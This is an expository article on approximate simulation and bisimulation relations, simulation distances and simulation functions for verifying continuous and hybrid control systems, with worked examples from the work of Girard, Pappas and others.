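# Approximate simulation relations and simulation functions for continuous and hybrid systems

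## Why exact matching between models fails for continuous systems

An approximate simulation relation is a mathematical guarantee that one model of a system that changes over time can follow whatever another model does, with their observed outputs never differing by more than a fixed tolerance. A simulation function lets one compute such a guarantee and its tolerance. Antoine Girard and George Pappas, then both at the University of Pennsylvania, introduced the two notions in 2005. Both ideas belong to control theory, which studies how to steer physical systems, and to formal verification, the part of computer science that proves properties of a system instead of testing for them.

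A model of an aircraft may have a hundred variables, but the methods available in the early 2000s for proving that an aircraft never leaves its safe flight conditions could handle only a few continuous ones. The obvious solution is to do the proof on a simpler model and carry the conclusion back to the full one, which requires a precise statement of how the two models relate. Computer science already had such statements for programs and digital circuits, but they required the two models to have exactly the same observable behavior, which is far too strict for physical systems.

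### Transition systems

Programs and differential equations are written in different forms, so comparing them requires a common format, the transition system. *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems* (Girard, Julius and Pappas, 2007) defines a transition system as a set Q of states, which may be infinite; a set Q⁰ of initial states; a set Σ of labels; steps q –σ→ q′ from one state to another under a label σ; and an output ⟨⟨q⟩⟩ for every state q. The output is the part of the state that an observer can see. An aircraft's state might include fuel, engine temperature and the flexing of the wings, while its output is only position and speed.

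A run starts in an initial state and proceeds step by step. The observer records the outputs along the run, not the states. The system is safe if no run produces an output in a given unsafe set.

A differential equation has no built-in steps, but we can define them by using durations as labels. For dx/dt = f(x), the step x –t→ x′ exists exactly when a solution starting at x reaches x′ after time t. Every duration is a label, however short, so the steps capture all the information in the solutions.

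Most models of interest are also nondeterministic, meaning that the state and the label together do not determine the next state. Girard and Pappas, in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems* (2005), use the example dx/dt = −x + u, where u may take any value between 0 and 1 and may change at any moment. From x = 2, a step of duration 1 can end anywhere between about 0.74 and 1.37, depending on how u varies during the step. The input u might represent wind, an unknown load, or a choice that the modeller decided not to model.

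Nondeterminism does not assign probabilities to outcomes. Van der Schaft (2004) states in *Equivalence of dynamical systems by bisimulation* that the term has no stochastic meaning, and Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues (1999) point out in *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems* that a uniform probability distribution differs from complete ignorance about the outcome. A guarantee for a nondeterministic system has to cover every possible u, including unexpected ones.

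### Exact simulation and bisimulation

Take two transition systems A and B with the same labels and the same kind of output. A simulation relation of A by B is a pairing of A's states with B's states that meets two conditions:

1. Paired states have equal outputs.
2. For every step of A from a paired state, B has a step under the same label from the partner state, and the two steps lead to states that are again a pair.

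B simulates A if some such pairing matches every initial state of A with an initial state of B. By induction, every run of A then has a corresponding run of B with the same outputs throughout. So if B never produces an unsafe output, neither does A.

Two delivery carts each drive from a depot to a junction, then turn left to a workshop or right to a store. The output is the cart's current place. The first cart chooses its turn at the junction, while the second must choose earlier, because it has to pick a lane on the way and each lane permits only one of the turns. An observer who records the places gets the same records from both carts.

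The first cart simulates the second because both of the second cart's lanes can be paired with the first cart's single junction state, from which the first cart can match either turn. The second cart does not simulate the first, because it has already picked a lane when it reaches the junction, and the first cart can still turn the other way.

A bisimulation relation is a single pairing of states under which each system can match the steps of the other. No such relation pairs the carts' initial states, even though their records agree. Bisimulation is therefore a finer comparison than equality of records, and the two can differ only when a system is nondeterministic.

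Although safety depends only on the records, Girard and Pappas (2007) explain in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* that the stricter notion is useful because it is easier to check. One can check step by step whether a pairing is a simulation relation, and for finite systems this takes polynomial time. Comparing the full sets of records is computationally demanding for finite systems and infeasible for most infinite ones.

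The definitions carry over to differential equations unchanged. The system dx/dt = −x + u from above simulates the simpler system dx/dt = −x, because we can pair equal states and match every step by setting u = 0. The simpler system does not simulate the first, because it cannot match a step where u is above zero. The exact definition cannot express how close the two systems still are. Runs that start from the same state always stay less than 1 apart, since u adds at most 1 to the rate of change and the term −x keeps pulling the difference back toward zero.

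### Lyapunov functions and hybrid systems

A Lyapunov function lets one learn where a system goes without solving its equation. The energy of a pendulum with friction, for example, is never negative, is zero only when the pendulum hangs at rest, and never increases, so a pendulum with little energy now will never swing high later. For dx/dt = −x, the function V(x) = x² serves the same purpose as the energy, because its rate of change is 2x·(−x) = −2x², which is never positive. Establishing this only requires checking an inequality at each state. Simulation functions apply the same kind of check to the disagreement between two models.

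A hybrid system evolves continuously within modes and jumps between them. A heater with a thermostat has two modes, on and off, and the room temperature follows a different equation in each. The invariant of a mode is the region where the system may remain in that mode. For example, the heater may stay on only up to 22 degrees. A guard is the region where the system may jump, such as from on to off at any temperature above 21 degrees. A reset defines how a jump changes the state. The thermostat's reset leaves the temperature unchanged, while a bouncing ball's reset reverses its velocity at impact and reduces its speed.

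Girard and colleagues turn a hybrid system into a transition system with two kinds of label. Durations label the flow within a mode, and the symbol τ labels jumps, which take no time.

### Why equality is too much to ask

Suppose two engineers model the same thermometer, with time in minutes. In the first model the reading obeys dx/dt = 20 − x and settles at 20 degrees. In the second it obeys dy/dt = 20.01 − y and settles at 20.01. Exact simulation permits only pairs of states with equal readings, and the readings must stay equal as the models run. If both models start from the same reading, after t minutes they differ by 0.01·(1 − e⁻ᵗ), which is above zero for every positive t. So there is no exact simulation in either direction, and by the exact standard the two models are unrelated, even though this difference is smaller than the error of most real thermometers.

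Even when two models match exactly, a small change to one can break the match. For example, suppose a full model has two variables, with dx₁/dt = −x₁ + c·x₂ and dx₂/dt = −2x₂, and its output is x₁. If c is zero, x₂ has no effect on the output, and the full model is bisimilar to the one-variable model dz/dt = −z with output z. The bisimulation pairs each state (x₁, x₂) with z = x₁.

Now let c be 0.001. Equal outputs stay equal only if c·x₂ is zero, so the pairing now includes only states where x₂ starts at zero. The reduction is lost, and it would also be lost with c = 10⁻¹². Yet with c = 0.001, if x₂ starts at 1 and the outputs start equal, they never differ by more than 0.00025.

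The example is typical. Van der Schaft proved that for linear systems a pairing is a bisimulation relation exactly when certain equalities and inclusions hold between subspaces built from the matrices of the two models. Small errors in the matrices can break these conditions, just as a slight tilt can take a line out of a plane, and matrices that come from measurement always contain some error. Adding variables to the simple model can account for the errors but makes it less simple, which Girard and Pappas identify as the limit on how far exact relations can compress a model.

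The same problem arises with probabilities. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025), compare a fair coin, tossed until it lands tails, with one that lands tails with probability ½ + ε. The two are bisimilar only when ε = 0. A distance between their behaviours is a more sensible measure here. It equals ε/(½ + ε), or about 0.02 for a coin that lands tails 51 percent of the time.

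### Where the tolerance came from

Control engineers had long approximated large deterministic models with smaller ones and bounded the error, a practice called model reduction. Girard and Pappas explained in 2005 why this was not enough for safety proofs. The usual methods assume that the system starts at equilibrium, so they ignore the transient phase, when the system may well become unsafe. Some of their error bounds cover only the total squared error over time, which can be small even if the error is briefly large. A safety proof needs a bound that holds at every instant, for every starting state and every disturbance.

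Computer scientists started with exact relations and turned to approximation because they found the exact ones brittle. In 1990, Alessandro Giacalone, Chi-Chang Jou and Scott Smolka observed that tiny changes in probabilities can stop two processes from being probabilistically bisimilar, and proposed measuring the distance between processes instead. In 1999, Desharnais and colleagues built a family of such distances, in which two processes are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

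A distance is preferable to a relation that only labels systems "close", because closeness is not transitive. A may be within 0.01 of B, and B within 0.01 of C, while A and C are 0.02 apart. With a distance, the triangle inequality bounds how such differences add up. One motivating case was a component of a telephone switch that had to respond to alarms from another system. That system was available only as a black box, so nobody could hope for an exact model of it.

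Luca de Alfaro, Marco Faella and Mariëlle Stoelinga then studied systems whose basic properties are quantities instead of truth values. Their *Linear and Branching System Metrics* (2005), based on a 2004 conference paper, turns simulation and bisimulation into distances for such systems and gives algorithms for computing these distances in finite systems.

Researchers had meanwhile applied the exact notions to continuous systems. In *Bisimilar linear systems* (2004) and related work with colleagues, Pappas studied when a linear system is bisimilar to a lower-dimensional projection of itself. Van der Schaft extended this to any two linear systems and remarked that computer science and control theory had developed "concurrently but without communication".

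From 2005 on, Girard and Pappas developed an approximate version of the exact definition. It still pairs states step by step, but the outputs of paired states only have to start and remain within a tolerance ε of each other, rather than be equal. Setting ε to zero gives back the exact definition. Their 2007 article presented the first framework of this kind to cover discrete and continuous systems together, and the extension to hybrid systems appeared in the same year.

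Allowing a tolerance still requires choosing how to measure distance between systems, and the right choice depends on the application. Desharnais (2025), in *ε-Distance via Lévy-Prokhorov Lifting*, compares a perfect communication channel with one that loses each message with probability ε. Under one well-established measure, the distance between them is ε. Under another it is 1, the maximum, because the faulty channel is almost certain to fail over a long enough time. The first measure is more useful for sending a single message, and the second for a channel that must never fail.

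Under exact bisimulation, any goal that concerns only the outputs holds in both models or in neither. Approximate agreement doesn't guarantee this. If the two thermometers both start at 15 degrees, their readings stay within 0.01 degrees of each other forever. Yet the goal "the reading never rises above 20" holds in the first model and fails in the second after a little over six minutes. The goal "never above 20.01" would hold in both, and if the goal were to keep the average reading low, changing models would raise the average by less than 0.01 degrees. This raises the question of how far a goal stated in one model still applies in another that agrees with it only within a tolerance.

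## Approximate simulation relations and the distance between two systems

To limit how far the outputs of paired states may differ, we need a metric d, which assigns a distance to any two outputs. This distance is zero only between identical outputs, does not depend on their order, and satisfies the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third output is never shorter than the direct route. For a thermometer, d is the absolute difference in degrees. If the output combines an aircraft's position and speed, the modeller must decide how many metres of difference in position count as much as a difference of one metre per second in speed, and every tolerance depends on that decision.

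### The definition

Let A and B be transition systems with the same labels and the same kind of output, and let ε be a number that is zero or larger. Girard and Pappas call a set R of pairs (a, b), with a a state of A and b a state of B, an approximate simulation relation of A by B with precision ε if every pair in R meets two conditions:

1. d(⟨⟨a⟩⟩, ⟨⟨b⟩⟩) ≤ ε.
2. For every step a –σ→ a′ of A, B has a step b –σ→ b′ such that (a′, b′) is again in R.

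B simulates A with precision ε if some such R pairs every initial state of A with an initial state of B. R is an approximate bisimulation relation if A can also match every step of B in the same way. The two systems are approximately bisimilar with precision ε if some such bisimulation relation pairs every initial state of each system with an initial state of the other.

It follows by induction that B can match any run of A. Let a₀ –σ₀→ a₁ –σ₁→ a₂ and so on be a run of A. Since a₀ is initial, B has an initial state b₀ with (a₀, b₀) in R. If B has reached a state bᵢ with (aᵢ, bᵢ) in R, and the run of A continues to aᵢ₊₁ under the label σᵢ, then by condition 2 B has a step under the same label to some bᵢ₊₁ with (aᵢ₊₁, bᵢ₊₁) in R. B therefore has a run with the same labels, and by condition 1 the outputs of the two runs differ by at most ε at every step.

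The same bound holds at every step, because each step has to lead back into R. If the error between two models grows without bound, no suitable R exists. A clock that gains one second a day eventually drifts arbitrarily far from a correct clock, so neither simulates the other with any finite precision, even though they differ little over a single day.

The two thermometers, with dx/dt = 20 − x and dy/dt = 20.01 − y, do have such a relation. Let R contain all pairs with |x − y| ≤ 0.01. The difference e = y − x obeys de/dt = 0.01 − e, so if e starts between −0.01 and 0.01, it moves toward 0.01 and never passes it. R is therefore an approximate bisimulation relation with precision ε = 0.01. No smaller ε works, because e approaches 0.01 from every starting point.

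The definition limits only the distance between outputs, so the parts of two paired states that don't appear in the outputs may be far apart. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) studies a model of opinions in a social network, where an observer sees only a yes or no from each person. Close answers do not imply close opinions, so the paper also requires the states to be close.

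Other variants change condition 1. If only high outputs are dangerous, a one-sided bound is enough. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) requires only that the output of A never exceed that of B by more than ε, and the same induction still works. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) replaces the single number ε with a relation that specifies which states are close enough, so the tolerance can vary from region to region.

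### Proving safety with a margin

If B simulates A with precision ε, and every output that B can produce is more than ε away from the unsafe set, then A is safe. If some run of A had an unsafe output y, B would have a run with an output within ε of y, which contradicts the assumption. In practice, one enlarges the unsafe set by ε on all sides and checks that B's outputs never enter the enlarged set. For a continuous system, this check establishes safety at every instant.

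If B does enter the enlarged set, we can't tell whether A is unsafe or ε is just too large. To prove that A is unsafe, we need the opposite relation, in which A simulates B with precision ε, and B has to reach an output whose whole ε-neighbourhood is unsafe.

Girard and Pappas tried the method on a linear system with 100 variables. Its motion grows in six directions and dies out in the other 94, and they chose the dynamics of those 94 at random. Their first simple model kept only the six growing directions. Its ε was so large that the enlarged unsafe set overlapped the outputs this model could reach, even though the full system is safe. A second model, with ten variables, also kept the four directions that die out most slowly. Its ε was smaller, and the proof succeeded.

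On a 700 MHz Pentium 3, computing the reachable outputs took 51 seconds for the full system. The six-variable model took less than a second and the ten-variable model about four, including the time to compute a bound on ε. The saving is modest, and the case is easy because the system is linear and has no disturbance. More generally, a safety margin reduces the computation needed for verification. If the unsafe set had been further away, six variables might have been enough.

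### Four ways to measure the distance

Proving safety with any valid ε is sound, but a smaller ε lets the proof succeed more often. The smallest possible ε is therefore a natural measure of how far apart two systems are. Girard and Pappas define four such distances, which differ in how much of the systems' behaviour they compare. Below, sup and inf stand for the largest and smallest values, or for the limiting values if these don't exist.

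- The reachability distance from A to B is sup inf d(y, z), where the sup runs over all outputs y that A can produce and the inf over all outputs z that B can produce.
- The language distance compares whole records. Two records with the same labels are as far apart as their outputs at the worst step, and records with different labels are infinitely far apart. The language distance from A to B is the sup, over all records of A, of the distance to the nearest record of B.
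- The simulation distance from A to B is the inf of all ε for which B simulates A with precision ε.
- The bisimulation distance is the inf of all ε for which A and B are approximately bisimilar with precision ε.

Each of these distances from A to B is at least as large as the one before it. Every reachable output occurs in some record, so the reachability distance cannot exceed the language distance. By the induction above, the language distance cannot exceed the simulation distance. Every approximate bisimulation relation is also an approximate simulation relation, so the simulation distance cannot exceed the bisimulation distance.

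The reachability distance would be ideal for a safety proof, but computing it requires the reachable outputs of the full model, which we hoped to avoid computing. It also ignores timing. If one lamp blinks in the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 and another in the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, their reachability distance is 0 but their language distance is 1.

All of these distances except the bisimulation distance depend on direction. An example is the pair of systems dx/dt = −x + u, with u anywhere between 0 and 1, and dz/dt = −z + 0.5, with the same initial states. The first simulates the second exactly, because u can be held at 0.5. The second simulates the first with precision 0.5, because u never differs from 0.5 by more than 0.5. The distance is therefore 0 in one direction and 0.5 in the other. *S³* (2026) measures both a forward and a reverse simulation distance between a system and a finite model of it.

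### Choosing early and choosing late

The two delivery carts from the discussion of exact simulation show how much these distances can differ. Here, numbers replace the places, and there is only one label. System A starts at output 0, steps to a middle state that also has output 0, and only then goes to either 1 or −1, where it stays forever. System B also starts at 0, but it has two middle states with output 0. One leads only to 1 and the other only to −1, so B's first step determines its final output.

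Both systems produce the same two records, 0, 0, 1, 1, … and 0, 0, −1, −1, …, so the language distance is 0 in both directions. A simulates B with precision 0, just as the first cart simulates the second.

To simulate A, B must match A's first step by moving to one of its own middle states, say the one that leads to 1. A can then go to −1 while B can only go to 1, so their outputs differ by 2. The other middle state leads to the same difference when A goes to 1. Precision 2 always works because no two outputs here differ by more than 2.

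| Distance | From A to B | From B to A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reachability | 0 | 0 |
| Language | 0 | 0 |
| Simulation | 2 | 0 |
| Bisimulation | 2 | 2 |

Girard (2013), in *Symbolic Control of Incrementally Stable Systems*, uses an equivalent example with a third system, which corresponds here to a system C whose output is always 0. The distance from A to C is 1 by the language, simulation and bisimulation measures. B therefore approximates A better than C does by language distance, but C approximates A better by simulation distance, even though C never branches.

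This matters in a safety proof. Suppose outputs of 1.5 and above are unsafe. A never goes above 1, so it is safe. We can't prove this using B and its simulation distance of 2, because B reaches 1, which is only 0.5 from the unsafe set. We can prove it using C, since its output stays 1.5 away and the tolerance is 1. B would also work if we knew that the language distance from A to B is 0. The simulation distance is easier to compute than the language distance, but it is sometimes too pessimistic for proving safety.

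The bisimulation distance can be even more pessimistic. If we add to A a second middle state from which only 1 is possible, the old and new versions of A simulate each other exactly. But when the new version moves to the added state, the old one can only match this move by going to its single middle state, from which it can go on to −1. The new version can then only go to 1, so the bisimulation distance is 2.

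### Why deterministic systems are simpler

A system is deterministic here if it has one initial state and at most one step under each label from every state. If B is deterministic, the language distance and the simulation distance from A to B are equal, because B has at most one run for each sequence of labels, so there is no early choice that could turn out to be wrong.

To prove this, suppose the language distance from A to B is ε. We pair a state a of A with a state b of B whenever the same finite sequence of labels can lead A to a and B to b. Girard and Pappas assume that every state has a successor, so any run of A that reaches a can continue forever. B has a run with the same labels whose outputs stay within ε of those of A's run. Since B has only one run with those labels, it reaches b when A's run reaches a. Paired states therefore have outputs within ε of each other. Steps from paired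 states under the same label lead to another pair, so the pairing is an approximate simulation relation with precision ε. If A is also deterministic, the bisimulation distance equals the larger of the two language distances.

Whether a system is deterministic depends on what its labels record. The system dx/dt = −x + u is nondeterministic if its labels record only durations. If each label also records how u varies during the step, the system is deterministic, but a second system can then match a step only by using the same u.

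The result fails under another common definition of "deterministic". The systems in *Linear and Branching System Metrics* have no labels, and a system there is deterministic if the possible next states from any state all have different outputs. If we change the outputs of B's two middle states from 0 to 0.1 and −0.1, A and B are both deterministic in this sense. The language distance from A to B is then only 0.1, but the simulation distance is still 2 because B still branches too early to match A.

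### Computing the simulation distance

Checking a given ε amounts to looking for a suitable relation R. If several relations satisfy the two conditions, so does their union, which means that there is always a largest one. Girard and Pappas find it by elimination, as computer scientists do for exact simulation:

1. Start with all pairs (a, b) whose outputs differ by at most ε.
2. Remove every pair in which A has a step that B cannot match with a step to a remaining pair.
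3. Repeat until nothing changes. B simulates A with precision ε exactly if every initial state of A still has an initial partner.

In the early-choice example with any ε below 2, the starting set excludes the pairs of states whose outputs are 1 and −1. The first round removes the pairs of A's middle state with each of B's middle states. The second round removes the pair of initial states, so B does not simulate A with precision ε.

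The elimination always stops if there are finitely many states, but otherwise it may go on forever. Even then, the shrinking sets converge to the largest relation under suitable conditions.

Instead of repeating all this for each ε, one can compute a number for every pair of states. Start with f₀(a, b) = d(⟨⟨a⟩⟩, ⟨⟨b⟩⟩), and let fₙ₊₁(a, b) be the larger of two numbers:

- the present difference d(⟨⟨a⟩⟩, ⟨⟨b⟩⟩), and
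- sup inf fₙ(a′, b′), where the sup runs over all steps a –σ→ a′ of A and the inf over all steps b –σ→ b′ of B under the same label.

These numbers never decrease as n grows, and their limit f(a, b) is the branching distance, which *Linear and Branching System Metrics* introduced for finite systems. The pairs with f(a, b) ≤ ε form the largest relation for that ε. In the example, f₀ is 2 for the pairs with outputs 1 and −1, f₁ is 2 for the pairs of middle states, and f₂ is 2 for the pair of initial states.

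The simulation distance between the systems is the value of f when A starts in the initial state that is hardest for B to match, and B starts in the initial state that matches it best. This holds for systems that satisfy the regularity conditions described below, as all finite systems do.

We can think of this as a game in which one player moves A and tries to drive the outputs apart, while the other sees each move and answers with a move of B. The language distance corresponds to a similar game in which the first player cannot see where B is. In the early-choice example, the first player wins by seeing which middle state B has entered and then going the other way. If the first player cannot see B, neither of the two plans for A is sure to work, because B has a run that matches each one.

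Hiding B's position makes the game much harder to solve. According to *Linear and Branching System Metrics*, computing the language distance between finite systems is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, none of which has a known polynomial-time algorithm. The branching distance can be computed in polynomial time, with at most n² rounds for n states. In *Computing Branching Distances Using Quantitative Games*, Fahrenberg, Legay and Quaas later gave a general method for computing a family of branching distances by turning each into a path-building game.

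*Linear and Branching System Metrics* also allows a discount factor α, which multiplies a difference i steps in the future by αⁱ. The distance from A to B in the example is then 2α², or 0.5 for α = ½. Discounting makes sense if late errors matter less, but a safety proof can't use it, because an aircraft must stay within its safe conditions at all times.

For infinite systems, Girard and Pappas replace the rounds with an equation. The branching distance is the smallest function f that satisfies f(a, b) = max(d(⟨⟨a⟩⟩, ⟨⟨b⟩⟩), sup inf f(a′, b′)). In the example, the function that equals 2 everywhere is also a solution. The smallest solution is often too hard to compute for a system described by a differential equation, but functions that satisfy the equation with ≥ in place of =, called simulation functions, still give upper bounds on it.

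### When distance zero means exact simulation

If B simulates A exactly, the simulation distance from A to B is zero. The converse can fail because the distance is an infimum over ε, which may not be attained. Suppose A always outputs 0, and B has infinitely many initial states with outputs 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. B's output never changes from its initial value. For every positive ε, B has an initial state from which its output stays within ε of A's. The distance is therefore zero, but B does not simulate A exactly because none of its states has output 0.

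The same can happen with differential equations. Suppose u in dx/dt = −x + u can take any value in (0, 1]. This system can follow dx/dt = −x with any positive precision if u is kept small enough, but it can't do so exactly because u is never 0.

In both cases the missing element is a limit, the output 0 in one and the input u = 0 in the other. Girard and Pappas exclude such gaps by requiring the systems to be regular. The main conditions are that the initial states form a compact set (closed and bounded, in finite-dimensional space), the output depends continuously on the state, and the states reachable in one step under a given label form a compact set that varies continuously with the starting state. All finite systems are regular. A differential equation with a disturbance is also regular if the initial states form a compact set, the output is continuous, and the possible velocities at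 each point form a compact convex set that changes at a limited rate from point to point.

For regular systems, distance zero implies exact simulation. Let Rε be the largest relation for precision ε. These relations shrink as ε goes to zero, and regularity makes each of them closed, so it contains its limits. For every positive ε, an initial state a of A has a partner in Rε among the initial states of B. By compactness, some sequence of these partners, with ε going to zero, converges to an initial state b of B. Because the relations are closed and shrink with ε, (a, b) belongs to all of them. The outputs of a and b therefore differ by at most ε for every positive ε, so they are equal. The same argument applied to steps shows that the pairs common to all the Rε form an exact simulation relation.

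This gap rarely matters in engineering practice, because any safety margin, however small, covers it. But Girard and Pappas need the theorem to show that zero distance in their theory recovers exact simulation.

### Chains of models and models with parts

If B simulates A with precision ε₁ and C simulates B with precision ε₂, then C simulates A with precision ε₁ + ε₂. The proof relates a state a of A to a state c of C whenever some state b of B is related to both. When A takes a step, B can match it, and C can match B's step, so the new states of A and C are again related through a state of B. By the triangle inequality, their outputs differ by at most ε₁ + ε₂.

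If a team revises a model ten times and each new version simulates the previous one with precision 0.05, the last version simulates the original with precision 0.5. This is the best precision that follows from the ten bounds. The distance is 0.5 if every revision raised all outputs by 0.05, but it may be much smaller if some revisions raised the outputs and others lowered them. To find out, the team has to compare the last version with the original directly.

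For a fixed positive ε, the relation "simulates with precision ε" is therefore not transitive. Approximate bisimilarity is not transitive either, and *A Modal Characterization of Alternating Approximate Bisimilarity* (2012) points out that it is not always an equivalence relation. Exact bisimilarity sorts states into classes, and one can shrink a model by merging each class into a single state. With a positive ε, there may be no such classes to merge. Allowing any finite precision restores transitivity but gives a very weak relation. For example, any two systems whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 simulate each other with precision 1, as long as every label is always available in both.

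Tolerances also add when a model consists of parts. The synchronous composition A₁ ‖ A₂ runs two systems side by side. It takes a step under a label only when both parts do, and its output is the pair of their outputs. Girard and Pappas prove that if B₁ simulates A₁ with precision ε₁ and B₂ simulates A₂ with precision ε₂, then B₁ ‖ B₂ simulates A₁ ‖ A₂ with precision ε₁ + ε₂, provided the distance between two pairs of outputs is the sum of the differences in each part. If the distance is the larger difference instead, the precision is the larger of ε₁ and ε₂. Either way, an engineer can simplify each part separately without analysing the whole.

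The corresponding statement for the reachability distance is false. The two lamps that blink 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 1, 0 have reachability distance 0. If we compose each with another lamp that blinks 0, 1, 0, 1, the first pair shows only (0, 0) and (1, 1), while the second shows only (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the distance between the compositions is 1. If "both lamps on" is the unsafe output, only the second composition is safe.

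### Allowing the labels to differ

The definition requires matching transitions to have the same label, so when labels are durations, the timing must match exactly. Suppose one lamp goes on after 1 second and another after 1.01 seconds. If the output is 0 when a lamp is off and 1 when it is on, the simulation distance between them is 1, the same as between a lamp that works and one that never goes on.

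*Approximate equivalence and synchronization of metric transition systems* (Julius, D'Innocenzo and colleagues, 2009) adds a second tolerance, μ, for differences between the labels of matching steps. With μ = 0.01, the second lamp simulates the first with output precision 0, because it can match the step that ends exactly when the first lamp turns on by taking a step 0.01 seconds longer. Along a chain of models, the output precisions add up, and so do the values of μ.

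The safety argument still holds for any μ, because it depends only on which outputs occur and not on when. Goals with deadlines also depend on timing, and the tolerance applies to each step separately, so the second system may be up to n·μ behind after n steps.

Julius and colleagues also let the parts of a composition synchronise on labels that are close but not identical, which suits parts that communicate over a slow or noisy channel. If the original parts can synchronise on labels up to μ apart, and their replacements have label tolerances μ₁ and μ₂, then the replacements must be allowed to synchronise on labels up to μ + μ₁ + μ₂ apart. The paper outlines how to use this for a controller and a plant that exchange rounded measurements over a digital link, but gives no numerical example.

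*Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) uses a similar tolerance, μ, for inputs. With μ = 0, its relation reduces to that of Girard and Pappas. With μ = ∞, it covers a definition Paulo Tabuada gave in 2009, in which the inputs of matching steps need not be related. For verification, one system only needs to be able to match the other's steps. For designing a controller, the paper recommends Tabuada's alternating version, which treats the inputs a controller chooses differently from the outcomes it cannot control.

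## Simulation functions as certificates of closeness

The branching distance gives the smallest valid tolerance for every pair of states, but for a differential equation it depends on the largest gap between outputs over every possible future run. A simulation function is an upper bound on this distance that we can check one pair of states at a time, without solving the equation.

### The definition

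Let A and B be transition systems as before. Girard and Pappas define a simulation function of A by B as a function V that assigns to each pair of states a number V(a, b), at least zero and possibly infinite, such that:

1. V(a, b) ≥ d(⟨⟨a⟩⟩, ⟨⟨b⟩⟩).
2. V(a, b) ≥ sup inf V(a′, b′), where the sup runs over all steps a –σ→ a′ of A and the inf over all steps b –σ→ b′ of B under the same label.

The pairs with V(a, b) ≤ ε make up the level set of V at ε, and the definition also requires every level set to be closed.

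Condition 2 ensures that B can respond to each step of A without increasing V, so V works like a Lyapunov function. The current output difference usually fails condition 2, because two states can have equal outputs now but differ in ways that affect later outputs. V must include those differences before they appear in the outputs.

Every level set of V is an approximate simulation relation. To prove this, take a pair with V(a, b) ≤ ε. By condition 1, the outputs differ by at most ε. Now let A step from a to a′. By condition 2, the infimum of V(a′, b′) over the states b′ that B can reach from b in one step under the same label is at most ε. Girard and Pappas assume that these states form a compact set. Since the level sets of V are also closed, some b′ achieves V(a′, b′) ≤ ε, so the new pair is in the same level set.

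A single function V thus gives a relation for every ε, and the initial states determine which ε we need. For each initial state a of A, we find the smallest value of V(a, b) over the initial states b of B. The ε we need is the largest of these values, and B simulates A with this precision. If this ε is zero, the simulation is exact.

The branching distance satisfies both conditions, and no simulation function is smaller. The rounds that compute it start with f₀, the output difference, which is at most V for any simulation function V by condition 1. If fₙ is at most V, then condition 2 implies that fₙ₊₁ is too, so their limit, the branching distance, is also at most V. A badly chosen V can therefore make the tolerance too large but never too small.

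### Differential equations and the order of choice

For two systems dx₁/dt = f₁(x₁, u₁) and dx₂/dt = f₂(x₂, u₂), the labels are durations, so condition 2 covers steps of every length. Checking it directly would require the solutions. Girard and colleagues use a condition on the rate of change instead. For a differentiable V, they require at every pair of states that

sup inf ∇V · (f₁(x₁, u₁), f₂(x₂, u₂)) ≤ 0,

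where the sup runs over u₁ and the inf over u₂. The vector ∇V contains the partial derivatives of V, so the product is the rate at which V changes as both systems run. If the inequality holds everywhere, then for every input signal u₁ there is a signal u₂ that keeps V at or below its starting value.

Because the sup comes first, we may choose u₂ after seeing u₁. This is legitimate because simulation only requires the second system to have a matching run. Girard and colleagues point out that robust control Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to design controllers for real machines, must meet a stronger requirement. There, u₂ is the controller's action, u₁ is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and a single action must make the function decrease for every possible disturbance.

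Suppose both systems have the form dx/dt = −x + u, with inputs u₁ and u₂ between 0 and 1, and they start from the same state. If we can see u₁, we can set u₂ = u₁, and the outputs stay equal. If we have to fix u₂ one unit of time in advance, the best choice is 0.5, and the outputs can differ by 0.32 at the end of that time.

For the inequality above, however, the order makes no difference. Neither input appears in the other system's equation, so the rate of change of V is the sum of a term that depends on u₁ and a term that depends on u₂. The worst u₁ and the best u₂ are therefore independent, and we can exchange sup and inf. In the example, we could keep the outputs together without seeing u₁ by setting u₂ to 1 when x₂ is below x₁ and to 0 when it is above. But unlike copying u₁, this rule requires infinitely fast switching once the outputs meet, and any delay lets them separate.

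### A disturbance that the simple model omits

Let the full model be dx/dt = −x + u + w, where u is an input such as heating and w is a disturbance between −0.2 and 0.2. The simple model, dz/dt = −z + u, omits w. Each model's output is its state. We give the simple model the same u as the full one, so the error e = x − z obeys de/dt = −e + w.

The function |e| satisfies condition 1 but not condition 2, because at e = 0 any nonzero w makes it grow. The function V = max(|e|, 0.2) satisfies both. When |e| is above 0.2, the term −e reduces the error faster than w can increase it, so V falls. When |e| is at most 0.2, V equals 0.2, and |e| cannot rise past 0.2 because the term −e is then as large in magnitude as the largest possible w.

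If every initial x has an initial z within 0.2 of it, the simple model simulates the full one with precision 0.2 at all times. No smaller precision is possible, because e tends to 0.2 if w stays at 0.2. If x may start anywhere between 0 and 1 but z must start at 0.5, the precision worsens to 0.5.

The result depends heavily on how fast errors decay. If we replace −x by −kx in the full model and −z by −kz in the simple one, the error obeys de/dt = −ke + w. For positive k, max(|e|, 0.2/k) is then a simulation function. The table gives the largest possible error when both models start from the same state.

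| Decay rate k | Error after 1 unit of time | Error after 100 units | Bound for all time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 20 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.21 | about 44,000 | none |

An engineer who tested the models over one unit of time would hardly notice a difference between the last three rows, but only one of them gives a usable bound over a long run.

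Following the error from step to step shows why. Let δ be the largest error that a single step adds when the models agree at its start, and let L be the factor by which a step multiplies an existing error. After each step, the error is at most δ plus L times the previous error. If L is below 1, an error that starts at zero never exceeds δ/(1 − L). With k = 1 and steps of length 1, L is about 0.37 and δ about 0.126, which gives 0.2 again. If L is 1, the bound after n steps is nδ, and if L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially.

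Testing short-term predictions from matching states measures only δ. A nonzero δ, however small, does not bound the long-run divergence of these two models unless the error dynamics contract (L < 1). If w changes sign often, the error at k = 0 may stay small for a long time, but a guarantee must also cover a w that stays at 0.2.

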